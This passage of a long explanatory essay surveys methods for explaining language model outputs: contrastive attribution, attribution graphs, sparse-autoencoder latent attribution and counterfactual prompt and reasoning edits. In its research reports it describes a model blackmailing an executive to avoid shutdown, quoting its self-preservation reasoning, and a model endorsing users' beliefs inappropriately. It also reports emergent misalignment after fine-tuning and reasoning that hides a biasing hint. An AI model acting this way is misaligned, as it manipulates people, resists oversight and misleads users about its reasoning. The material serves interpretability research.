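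Students guessed correctly 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Gradient-times-input raised this to 64.0% in its plain form and 65.6% in its contrastive form, and erasure raised it to 63.1% and 64.6%. Adding the foil therefore improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When GPT-2 was wrong, accuracy with contrastive explanations was 52%, barely better than chance. The foil improved students' opinion of the explanations far more than their predictions, raising the share of erasure explanations they called useful from 47% to 65%.

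### Following the difference through the layers

Erasure and gradients relate the prompt to the logits without describing what happens in between. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method that follows the difference in logits through the network. It relies on the structure of the transformer, the type of network used in most current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds to that vector. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately.

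The final vector at the last position determines the logits. Each token t has a fixed vector u(t), and its logit is the dot product of u(t) with the final vector. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the layers added, the logit is a sum too. If a layer adds v, its contribution to the logit difference is

v · u(t) − v · u(f).

One complication is that after a few layers, the vector at the position of "dog" also contains information from other words. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates what share of each vector came from each word of the prompt. If m(j, s) is the share of the vector at position j that came from word s, and Δ(j, t) is what attention adds to the logit of t from position j, then the credit of word s is

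c(s, t) = Σ m(j, s) × Δ(j, t),

where the sum runs over every layer and every position, and both quantities can differ from layer to layer. The contrastive credit is c(s, t) − c(s, f). In an example from the paper, the word "upon" makes up half of a vector that adds 10 to a logit and a quarter of another that adds 4. Its credit is 5 + 1 = 6.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence in which GPT-2 Small has to choose between "has" and "have", and the main noun of the subject is "report". ALTI-Logit credited "report". Gradient norm, gradient-times-input and erasure did not, and their results also differed from one another. On the grammatical tests, ALTI-Logit matched the rules more consistently than those three methods did, especially when the verb was far from its subject. The model was also much more likely to prefer the wrong candidate when ALTI-Logit gave little credit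 to the words that should have decided the choice. This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with a grammar rule, because it connects the scores with what the model did.

The formula covers only what attention adds, so it does not divide the MLPs' contributions among the words. Ferrando and colleagues studied those contributions separately and found single units with a consistent effect, such as one that raises "movie" relative to "movies" after "William described this". They recommend using ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool alongside other methods, and warn against treating it as a definitive explanation.

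### Choosing the right word to explain

A contrastive score can be accurate without tracing a choice back to the prompt. Yin and Neubig give the example of a model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French. It had already written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" when it chose "votre", the polite form of "your", over the familiar "ton". Without a foil, the method credited only English words. With the contrast, it credited "Vous" and "pouvez", which do make "votre" the right form. But the model had written those words itself, and the contrast does not explain why it began with "Vous". Similarly, if the translation of the tenant's letter contains "pourrais-tu", the verb ending fixes the form of address before the pronoun appears. She would need to go back to the first word that fixed the form of address.

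Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this search into their method in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They collected 926 failures by small open models on four standard tests, which covered instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks whose prompts averaged about 12,000 tokens. For each failure, four language models proposed the earliest token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on. The foil had to be a token that corrected the answer when the researchers substituted it for the wrong one, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the foil's by more than 1.

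Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, ranging from 17% for agent tasks to 41% for mathematics. The researchers set strict conditions to get clean cases, so looser conditions would include more failures. Even so, many realistic failures do not seem to come down to a choice between two words, or at least not to one that is easy to identify.

For the clean cases, Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit difference and distributes it backwards through the network to the prompt. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then scored a comma above "and". The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

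On all four tests, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. In most of the clean cases outside mathematics, the researchers could identify a pattern from the word scores alone, though this was their own judgement. Their masking experiment provides stronger evidence, since hiding about two of the highest-scoring tokens, on average, was enough to make the model abandon the wrong word.

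Much of the mathematics remained unexplained. In one case, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and, after "1.4", wrote 0 instead of the correct next digit, 1. Word scores help little here, because the numbers in the prompt were relevant to both digits and the error happened somewhere in the calculation.

### Building an attribution graph

To find such an error, an investigator needs to know what the network computed between the prompt and the output. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces neurons with units that are easier to interpret. The method was developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one output.

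1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs of the original model. Its units are called features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which only about 235 are active on a typical token. Many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital".
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. They hold these patterns fixed and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With these corrections, the imitation gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt.
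3. They calculate the influence of each active feature on each later one, which is the activity of the first multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of these influences.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
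5. They label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.
6. They suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The Anthropic team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state, which the prompt never names, on the way to the answer. But the team reported getting satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this example is not typical.

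A graph for a single word has the same weakness as a plain word score, since it includes support that the foil also received. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path ran from "plays" and "sport" and promoted basketball, football and other sports. Another ran from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball, which raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". The first path therefore explains little about why the model wrote "basketball" rather than "football", but it helps explain why the model wrote "basketball" rather than a word that isn't a sport.

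Tan and colleagues built their graphs directly from the logit difference, which handles the cancellation. But they tracked whole vectors instead of separate features, and they think this is why their graphs failed on so many mathematical errors. Ameisen and colleagues found readable steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 and 9 for the last digit. They warn against reading too much into the 98, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning would give 92.

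### What the graph leaves unexplained

Error nodes have no inputs, so the graph doesn't show what produced them. In one representative graph for an 18-layer research model, features and prompt words supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, and error nodes supplied the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the output followed paths that began at the prompt rather than at an error node.

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", "National" seemed to have almost no effect. They suspect that it worked mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out. A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen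 and colleagues, 2025), explains attention patterns in terms of features too and adds this information to the graphs.

The imitation may also reach the same output by different steps. The error nodes force its output to match the original model's on the original prompt, so the match is not evidence that the steps are right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore altered features and compared the effects in the imitation and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A claim about a long chain of steps is thus less secure than a claim about one step, unless someone has tested the whole chain, as the Anthropic team did by swapping Texas for California.

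Outsiders can now run such tests on models whose internals are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for building the graphs. Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, which hosts the interactive version of the software.

### When the contrast is between whole replies

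Someone who asks why a model gave dangerous advice rather than sensible advice is comparing two replies that may share hardly any words. The softmax denominators cancel only when the two tokens being compared follow the same text. Once the replies diverge, their later tokens follow different texts, so the denominators differ and no longer cancel. Explaining the first word that differs may not help either, because both kinds of advice can begin in almost any way.

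*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an OpenAI method that compares whole replies. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations (the numbers inside it at a given layer) as a combination of a few directions from a very large set, typically 2 million in OpenAI's work. These directions, called latents, play much the same role as the features above.

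Ideally, they would set each latent to its average level and measure how much less likely the reply became, but that would take 2 million runs. They approximate the effect instead. Let L be the loss, which is lower the more probable the reply, and let g be its gradient with respect to the activations a at one token of the prompt. If d is the latent's direction and ā is the average of the activations over many prompts, the latent's attribution at that token is

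δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

The first factor, −(g · d), measures how strongly increasing this latent would favour the reply. The second measures how far the latent is above its usual level. A latent at its usual level therefore gets no credit, even if increasing it would favour the reply. The researchers average δ over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the same average computed for a reply to that prompt without the bad behaviour. Anything that helped both replies, such as recognising the topic, should mostly cancel.

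In their first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing examined a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and which had begun to behave badly in unrelated conversations too. They compared 35 pairs of good and bad replies and selected the 100 latents with the largest differences. They then tested these by steering, which means generating new replies with a latent's direction added to or removed from the activations. Many could make the misaligned model behave better or make a well-behaved model behave worse. Latents chosen only because they were more active in the misaligned model than in the well-behaved one had weaker effects.

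The second case study used 148 pairs of replies from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The top latent was the same as in the first study. Adding it to well-behaved models increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" latent because it responds most to heated political writing and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme replies.

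Steering shows that a latent can cause a behaviour, but not that it caused a particular reply. The formula is meant to estimate whether it did, but it is a linear approximation, like gradient-times-input, and the researchers note that it can be poor. They also averaged over many prompts, so the result explains a tendency better than a single output. An operator with one alarming transcript would learn which latent to look for, but would still have to check whether it was active in that transcript.

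### What makes an explanation mechanistic

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. Their definition is stricter than common usage, which often applies the word to any account of a network's internals. The explanation must be model-level, which means it accounts for the probabilities the network computes and not the behaviour of a larger program around it. It must be ontic, which means it refers to things that exist in the network and not to convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, which means it traces a continuous chain from cause to effect. It must also be falsifiable.

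By this definition, the word scores for "Can you stop the dog from" are not mechanistic explanations. Erasing "dog" shows that the word had an effect but gives none of the steps. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin comes much closer. It names intermediate steps, and an unchanged answer after swapping the Texas features would have refuted it. But an attribution graph contains error nodes and unexplained attention patterns, so it only partly meets the condition about gaps. The provocative latent is a single intermediate cause, and most of the steps before and after it are missing.

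Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations layer by layer. They argue that a trained network contains a single true explanation of this second kind, which researchers can try to extract.

Two graphs of the same computation can show different steps, which gives some reason for caution about how close researchers are to tracing the steps a model takes. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and built two graphs, one with the cross-layer transcoder and one with a simpler transcoder for each layer. The average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long in the first graph and 3.7 in the second. The second contained a chain of Copenhagen features that the first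 merged into a single early step. At most one of the graphs can match the computation step for step. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter graph is easier to read but may hide steps the model took.

Requiring explanations to be model-level excludes much of what people ask about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that users deal with whole systems, in which a program may call tools, run several models, or sample many answers and choose among them. If an agent deletes a file after a search returns a misleading page, a graph can explain why the network gave the delete command a high probability once the page was in its input. How the page got there is a fact about the system and is easier to find in a log.

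### How much detail to give

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what its user already understands and wants to do with it. Someone who wants a rough way to steer a model needs less precision than someone who must guarantee its safety. They also admit that interpretability research rests on the conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn. Even if that is true, detailed accounts may not translate into useful general ones. They compare this to physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from the laws of particles.

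Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt by different amounts and found that smaller versions accounted for less of the input to the important nodes. The share was 87% with 236 nodes, 70% with 55 nodes (their default), and 58% with 27 nodes. A graph for a longer prompt can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections after pruning. Readers can only understand such a graph by concentrating on a few paths, and choosing those paths, like choosing a foil, requires judgement about what matters.

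Even 27 nodes would be too many for the tenant, and she could do nothing with them. She would only need a contrastive word score that traced the choice of "tu" over "vous" to "Hi Paul", because she could then rewrite the greeting. The developer might need the longer account. If the model also uses "tu" in letters to doctors and judges, it would help to know whether the model fails to represent the letter's formality, or represents it correctly but gives it too little weight, because the two faults may call for different training.

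## Editing the prompt to find what made the difference

The tenant can't see the logits inside her translation app, but she can still make a counterfactual edit. She changes only the greeting, from "Hi Paul" to "Dear Paul", translates both versions many times and compares how often "tu" appears. The same method can explain features of a whole reply that can't be reduced to a choice between two words, such as a refusal or a hostile tone.

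### How many responses to collect

Suppose a model refuses a pharmacist's question about medicine doses in 65% of runs, and she suspects that the word "overdose" is to blame. If she runs the question once with the word and once without it, the two results will differ 46% of the time even if the word has no effect. She therefore needs to compare rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates in n responses to each version, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

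SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

With 30 responses per version, a fall from 65% to 35% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the fall is about 2.4 standard errors. By convention, a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors is statistically significant, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. The pharmacist's result is not far above this threshold, and if the true rates are 65% and 35%, a repeat of the experiment would miss it about one time in three.

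Smaller effects require far more responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference (known as 80% power), she needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

responses per version. That is about 40 for a fall from 65% to 35%, and about 370 for a fall from 65% to 55%. Rare behaviour is expensive too. If an agent deletes a file in 3% of runs, it takes about 250 runs per version to show that a new wording has stopped it.

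Investigators also tend to try many edits. If they try 15 and none has a real effect, there is still about a 50% chance that at least one will look significant. They can guard against this by rerunning the most promising edit with new responses, or by requiring a much larger difference.

### Searching for the edit

The pharmacist had a suspect, but often nobody knows which part of a prompt to change. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, automated the search. CELL splits the prompt into short pieces, masks some of them, has a second model fill the gaps, and runs the result. A scoring function g then rates how the new response y(x) compares with the original response y(x₀), for example by how strongly it contradicts it. The aim is to find the edited prompt x that

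has the fewest edits to x₀, subject to g(x₀, y(x₀), y(x)) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold that the user chooses. Because every attempt costs a call to the model, CELL has a fixed budget and spends part of it on further changes to the edits that have scored best so far. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite answer when a question about "right-wing conservatism" became a question about "conservatism". But CELL scores a single response to each edited prompt, so unless the temperature is zero, the new answer may just be a different draw.

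*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) identifies this randomness as one of four obstacles to using counterfactual explanations on generated text. These explanations were already common for classifiers, which are programs that choose from a few fixed answers. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that a smaller loan would have been approved. A language model can produce a page of text, so it isn't obvious when the output counts as different. The paper's method uses a second program to label each response, for instance as toxic or not, and then explains that label.

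A prompt also differs from a loan application, which is a list of separate facts, because it has word order and grammar. The investigator therefore has to decide whether to edit words, sentences or whole documents, and must also choose what to put in place of deleted text. Goethals and colleagues mostly use underscores, which show the model that something is missing. To handle randomness, they run each prompt several times and combine the labels into one score, such as the share of responses that are toxic.

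Let F(S) be the score for the original prompt S, θ the threshold, and S∖E the prompt with the set of pieces E masked. Then E is an explanation if

F(S) > θ and F(S∖E) < θ, while F(S∖D) ≥ θ for every smaller set D inside E.

The last condition excludes unnecessary pieces. The algorithm first masks each piece alone and records those that bring the score below the threshold. It then tries combinations of the remaining pieces, smallest first, skipping any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. In the experiments, it stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

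Whether a word counts as the explanation depends on the score and threshold. When Goethals and colleagues asked GPT-2 100 times for "a horrible short story about a dog", the stories were negative on average. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, so the word explains the negative average. But many stories were still negative, so the word would not explain them under a stricter threshold that allowed hardly any negative stories.

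In a larger test, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo, wrote articles for news headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. One headline reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had challenged Trump to a debate. OLMo's articles leaned right in 8 of 10 runs with the full headline, in one run when "to" was masked, and in none when "Trump" was masked.

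Ten runs are too few to trust every such result. If a headline's true rate is 60% and masking has no effect, each masked version still has a 17% chance of scoring below 5 out of 10, so a ten-word headline would produce one or two false explanations on average. The combined results are stronger evidence. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words most strongly associated with right-leaning articles and looked for them in headlines they had not yet analysed. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time for the 100 headlines richest in these words, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%, which suggests that the wording mattered as well as the topic.

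### Finding and testing thousands of behaviours

Goethals and colleagues began with a behaviour they had chosen in advance. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which also finds the behaviours. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
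2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the same yes/no question about every response.
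4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and checks that each edit changed what its description claims.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

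The shorter names alone don't explain the improvement, because "multiplier" and "offset" also suppressed the mistake, while "upper" and "lower" triggered it. Gemma seems to have relied on names that suggest a range instead of doing the arithmetic. This explains why it gave the wrong range, but not how the network came to rely on the names or what in its training caused it to do so.

Other causes are harder to guess. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

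An investigation costs about two dollars, so the researchers could run thousands. They expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong and base their evaluations only on the measured effects of the edits. The same data can train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour.

### Testing tools that read activations

The researchers used CHIVE's results to test interpretability tools. They turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. With 30 responses per version, a change of 50 points is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The "false" label is less reliable, since an edit with a true effect of exactly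 30 points would show a measured change of 15 or less roughly one time in nine.

They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that an agent couldn't reproduce from a description of the edit. After they filtered the claims and balanced true and false ones, 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma remained.

A predictor agent then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder, like the one OpenAI used to find the "provocative" latent, lists the active features and their labels. All three had helped in earlier tests on models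 fine-tuned to hide a secret or a quirk.

The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
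| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers also found no benefit when they studied a different model, allowed more tool calls, or had another AI system spend a night improving the instructions for using the tools.

Their explanation is that the tools describe both the feature that the edit changes and the behaviour, but almost never connect the two. A judge model looked for explicit statements of cause in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation alone.

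Some descriptions were misleading. In one task, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore lowered, from 56% to 32%, its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

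This also suggests why the tools had worked on models with hidden quirks. A secret added by fine-tuning can show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which of its many features mattered.

The researchers note several limits to the result. The predictors could read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment, so the test doesn't cover steering. It also didn't include attribution graphs. The test is only a stand-in for the cases where people need such tools, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. In a post accompanying *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers note that Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The behaviour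 in those reports is often more complex, and a clean edit may be hard to design. For example, it is difficult to remove every sign that a conversation is a test without changing much else. The researchers still think the tools are valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

### When the edit changes more than it should

An edit that alters several things at once can change the behaviour and still leave the cause unclear. If the tenant replaces "Hi Paul" with "Dear Mr Martin", she changes both the greeting word and the form of the name, so a switch to "vous" could be due to either. Testing "Dear Paul" and "Hi Mr Martin" as well would separate them. This mistake is common even in careful work. CHIVE's filter for such edits removed about a tenth of the claims that reached it.

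A very small edit can also produce a strange prompt. Goethals and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an unfinished sentence about the website Breitbart and the Confederate flag, and it continued with toxic text in 9 of 100 runs. Replacing any one of "Under", "Bannon", "call", "published" or "high" with underscores reduced this to 2 or fewer. "Under" probably wasn't specifically responsible. The underscores may have made the text look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which people seldom complete with insults. An investigator could check this by replacing the words with natural alternatives, or by inserting underscores without removing anything.

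### When two causes hide each other

An edit may also have no effect even though it removes a cause. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to write a report and adds, "Free up some disk space while you're at it." One of the folders contains a note that reads "Temporary files, delete when finished." The agent deletes the folder in 29 of 30 runs. The investigator then removes the request, the note, or both:

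| | Note present | Note removed |
|---|---|---|
| Request present | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Request removed | 29 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Removing either one alone makes no real difference, because the other is enough to cause the deletions. An investigator who tests one edit at a time will therefore conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both almost ends the deletions.

On the simplest theory of causation, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. By that test, neither the request nor the note caused the deletions, although together they clearly did. Theories of actual causation, which try to define what caused a particular event, handle such cases in different ways. The legal scholar Richard Wright counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. The request and the model's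 training were enough together, but the training alone was not, so the request is a cause. The same reasoning makes the note a cause too.

Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of causation that lets the investigator change other factors before testing the one in question. With the note removed, adding the request raises deletions from 1 in 30 to 28 in 30, so the request counts as a cause. Halpern later proposed a version that allows other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under that version, the request and the note are the cause together, and each is part of it.

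On all these theories, investigators have reason to test edits in combination. The algorithm from Goethals and colleagues does this whenever masking a single piece isn't enough. In one of their prompts, a parody of an argument about rights, two sentences declared it immoral to infringe on dog ownership and to use coercion against a person's dog. Masking both brought the average negativity of Llama's stories from 0.96, close to the maximum, down to about zero, but masking either one alone did not bring it down to the threshold. This doesn't show that each sentence was sufficient on its own, since each might have contributed about half of the effect. The scores with one sentence masked would distinguish the two cases, because they would stay near 0.96 if each sentence was sufficient and fall part of the way if the effects added up.

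The number of responses needed to test every combination grows quickly. A prompt with 20 sentences has 190 pairs, so generating 30 responses per pair would take 5,700 responses. Removing all the suspected causes and adding them back one at a time often takes fewer. In the folder example, this would identify the request and the note in two experiments. But it would miss causes that only have an effect together, which removing one at a time would catch.

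If no edit has any effect, the behaviour may be the model's default. CHIVE found a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB, a programming language. It also used sine waves in other MATLAB tasks, but never when the target language was R or JavaScript. Edits to the user's data would not have revealed this pattern. Goethals and colleagues point out that a failed search in such cases suggests that the behaviour comes from the model rather than the wording of the prompt.

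### Editing the model's reasoning

Investigators can also edit the chain of thought, since it is part of the text that leads to the answer. A particular problem with these edits is that one cause can hide the effect of another. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations (2026)* reports that removing or altering single steps produced no useful findings about which steps mattered. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since the model could still reach the answer from the other steps.

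Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write the replacement. They cut the reasoning just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue 100 times, then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. Because the model often rewrites much the same sentence, they counted only the continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning. A sentence's importance is

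D( answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical.

On ten difficult mathematics problems, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt were more important than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, had suggested the opposite. Both results make sense because a calculation may be necessary for the answer, but if someone deletes it, the model will still do the calculation when an earlier plan calls for it.

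A deleted idea can also return several sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, then measured the effect. In their scenario, a model reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They studied cases in which the model blackmailed him. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues caution that a motive could still influence the model without appearing in its reasoning.

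They also compared handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail with sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced at the same point in its reasoning. Inserting the handwritten sentences barely changed the blackmail rate. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some ended the blackmail entirely. The handwritten ones often fitted badly with the surrounding text, and the model ignored or soon reversed them. So a weak effect from a handwritten edit is poor evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

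In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how often an error inserted into a model's reasoning leads to a wrong answer. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small model, had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The edits for the mathematics problems changed numbers or operations, while the others changed statements, so they also tried each kind of edit on the other kind of task. Numerical errors then led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic, and verbal errors in only 6.5% on the school problems. The difficulty of the task therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of edit. The exact percentages are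 less reliable, since Gemma may have rejected some altered steps only because they looked out of place.

Even an edit that preserves the meaning can affect the output. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tried seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine open models. The models usually recovered, even from false facts and random characters, though sometimes only after more than three times as much reasoning. But paraphrasing lowered their accuracy. It tended to remove expressions of doubt, such as "wait", which seem to help models catch mistakes. It was also a larger edit, rewriting all the reasoning up to that point, while the others changed only the latest step.

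Resampling can also trace the effect of something the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each chain of thought into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. The hint had biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider. For example, "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint. In such cases there may be no single sentence whose removal would have changed the answer.

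## Explaining an output as an instance of a general pattern

When no edit to the prompt changes an output, the output may be what the model usually does. An investigator can then offer a general-regularity explanation, which cites that wider pattern. "It made up the citation because language models often make up citations" is a poor explanation of this kind. A better one would identify what produces the pattern and when the pattern should not hold.

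### Deriving an event from a law

Hempel's covering-law view is the classic account of such explanations. In the deductive version, which he and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, an explanation is an argument whose premises are true and include at least one general law, and whose conclusion describes the event. For example, gases expand when heated at constant pressure, and someone heated the gas in this balloon at constant pressure, so it expanded. A law has to be more than a true generalisation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contrasts the law about gases with the statement that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. That may be true, but only by coincidence, so it doesn't explain why any particular member is bald.

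In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel also recognises two types of statistical explanation. An inductive-statistical explanation applies a statistical law to one event, such as a patient's recovery after taking penicillin. A deductive-statistical explanation derives one statistical regularity from others, so it explains a rate rather than a single event.

Philosophers soon found derivations that fit the deductive version but explain nothing. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow in the same way, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

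In Salmon's best-known counterexample, a man takes his wife's birth control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. This outcome follows from the generalization that no man who takes these pills becomes pregnant, but the pills made no difference. Similarly, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a medical machine learning model that learned to predict disease from the watermark each hospital left on its chest X-rays. The watermark helped predict disease but didn't explain why any patient was ill.

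In both counterexamples, the law doesn't identify a cause. So showing that a pattern predicts a model's outputs well is not enough to show that it explains them.

### What could serve as a law

CSET lists five influences on a model's behaviour: its data, its training goals, its architecture, the system around it and the context of the conversation. The surrounding system can produce a pattern that looks like a property of the model. Many users noticed that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, refused to criticise China's ruling party, but the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the model and ran it themselves.

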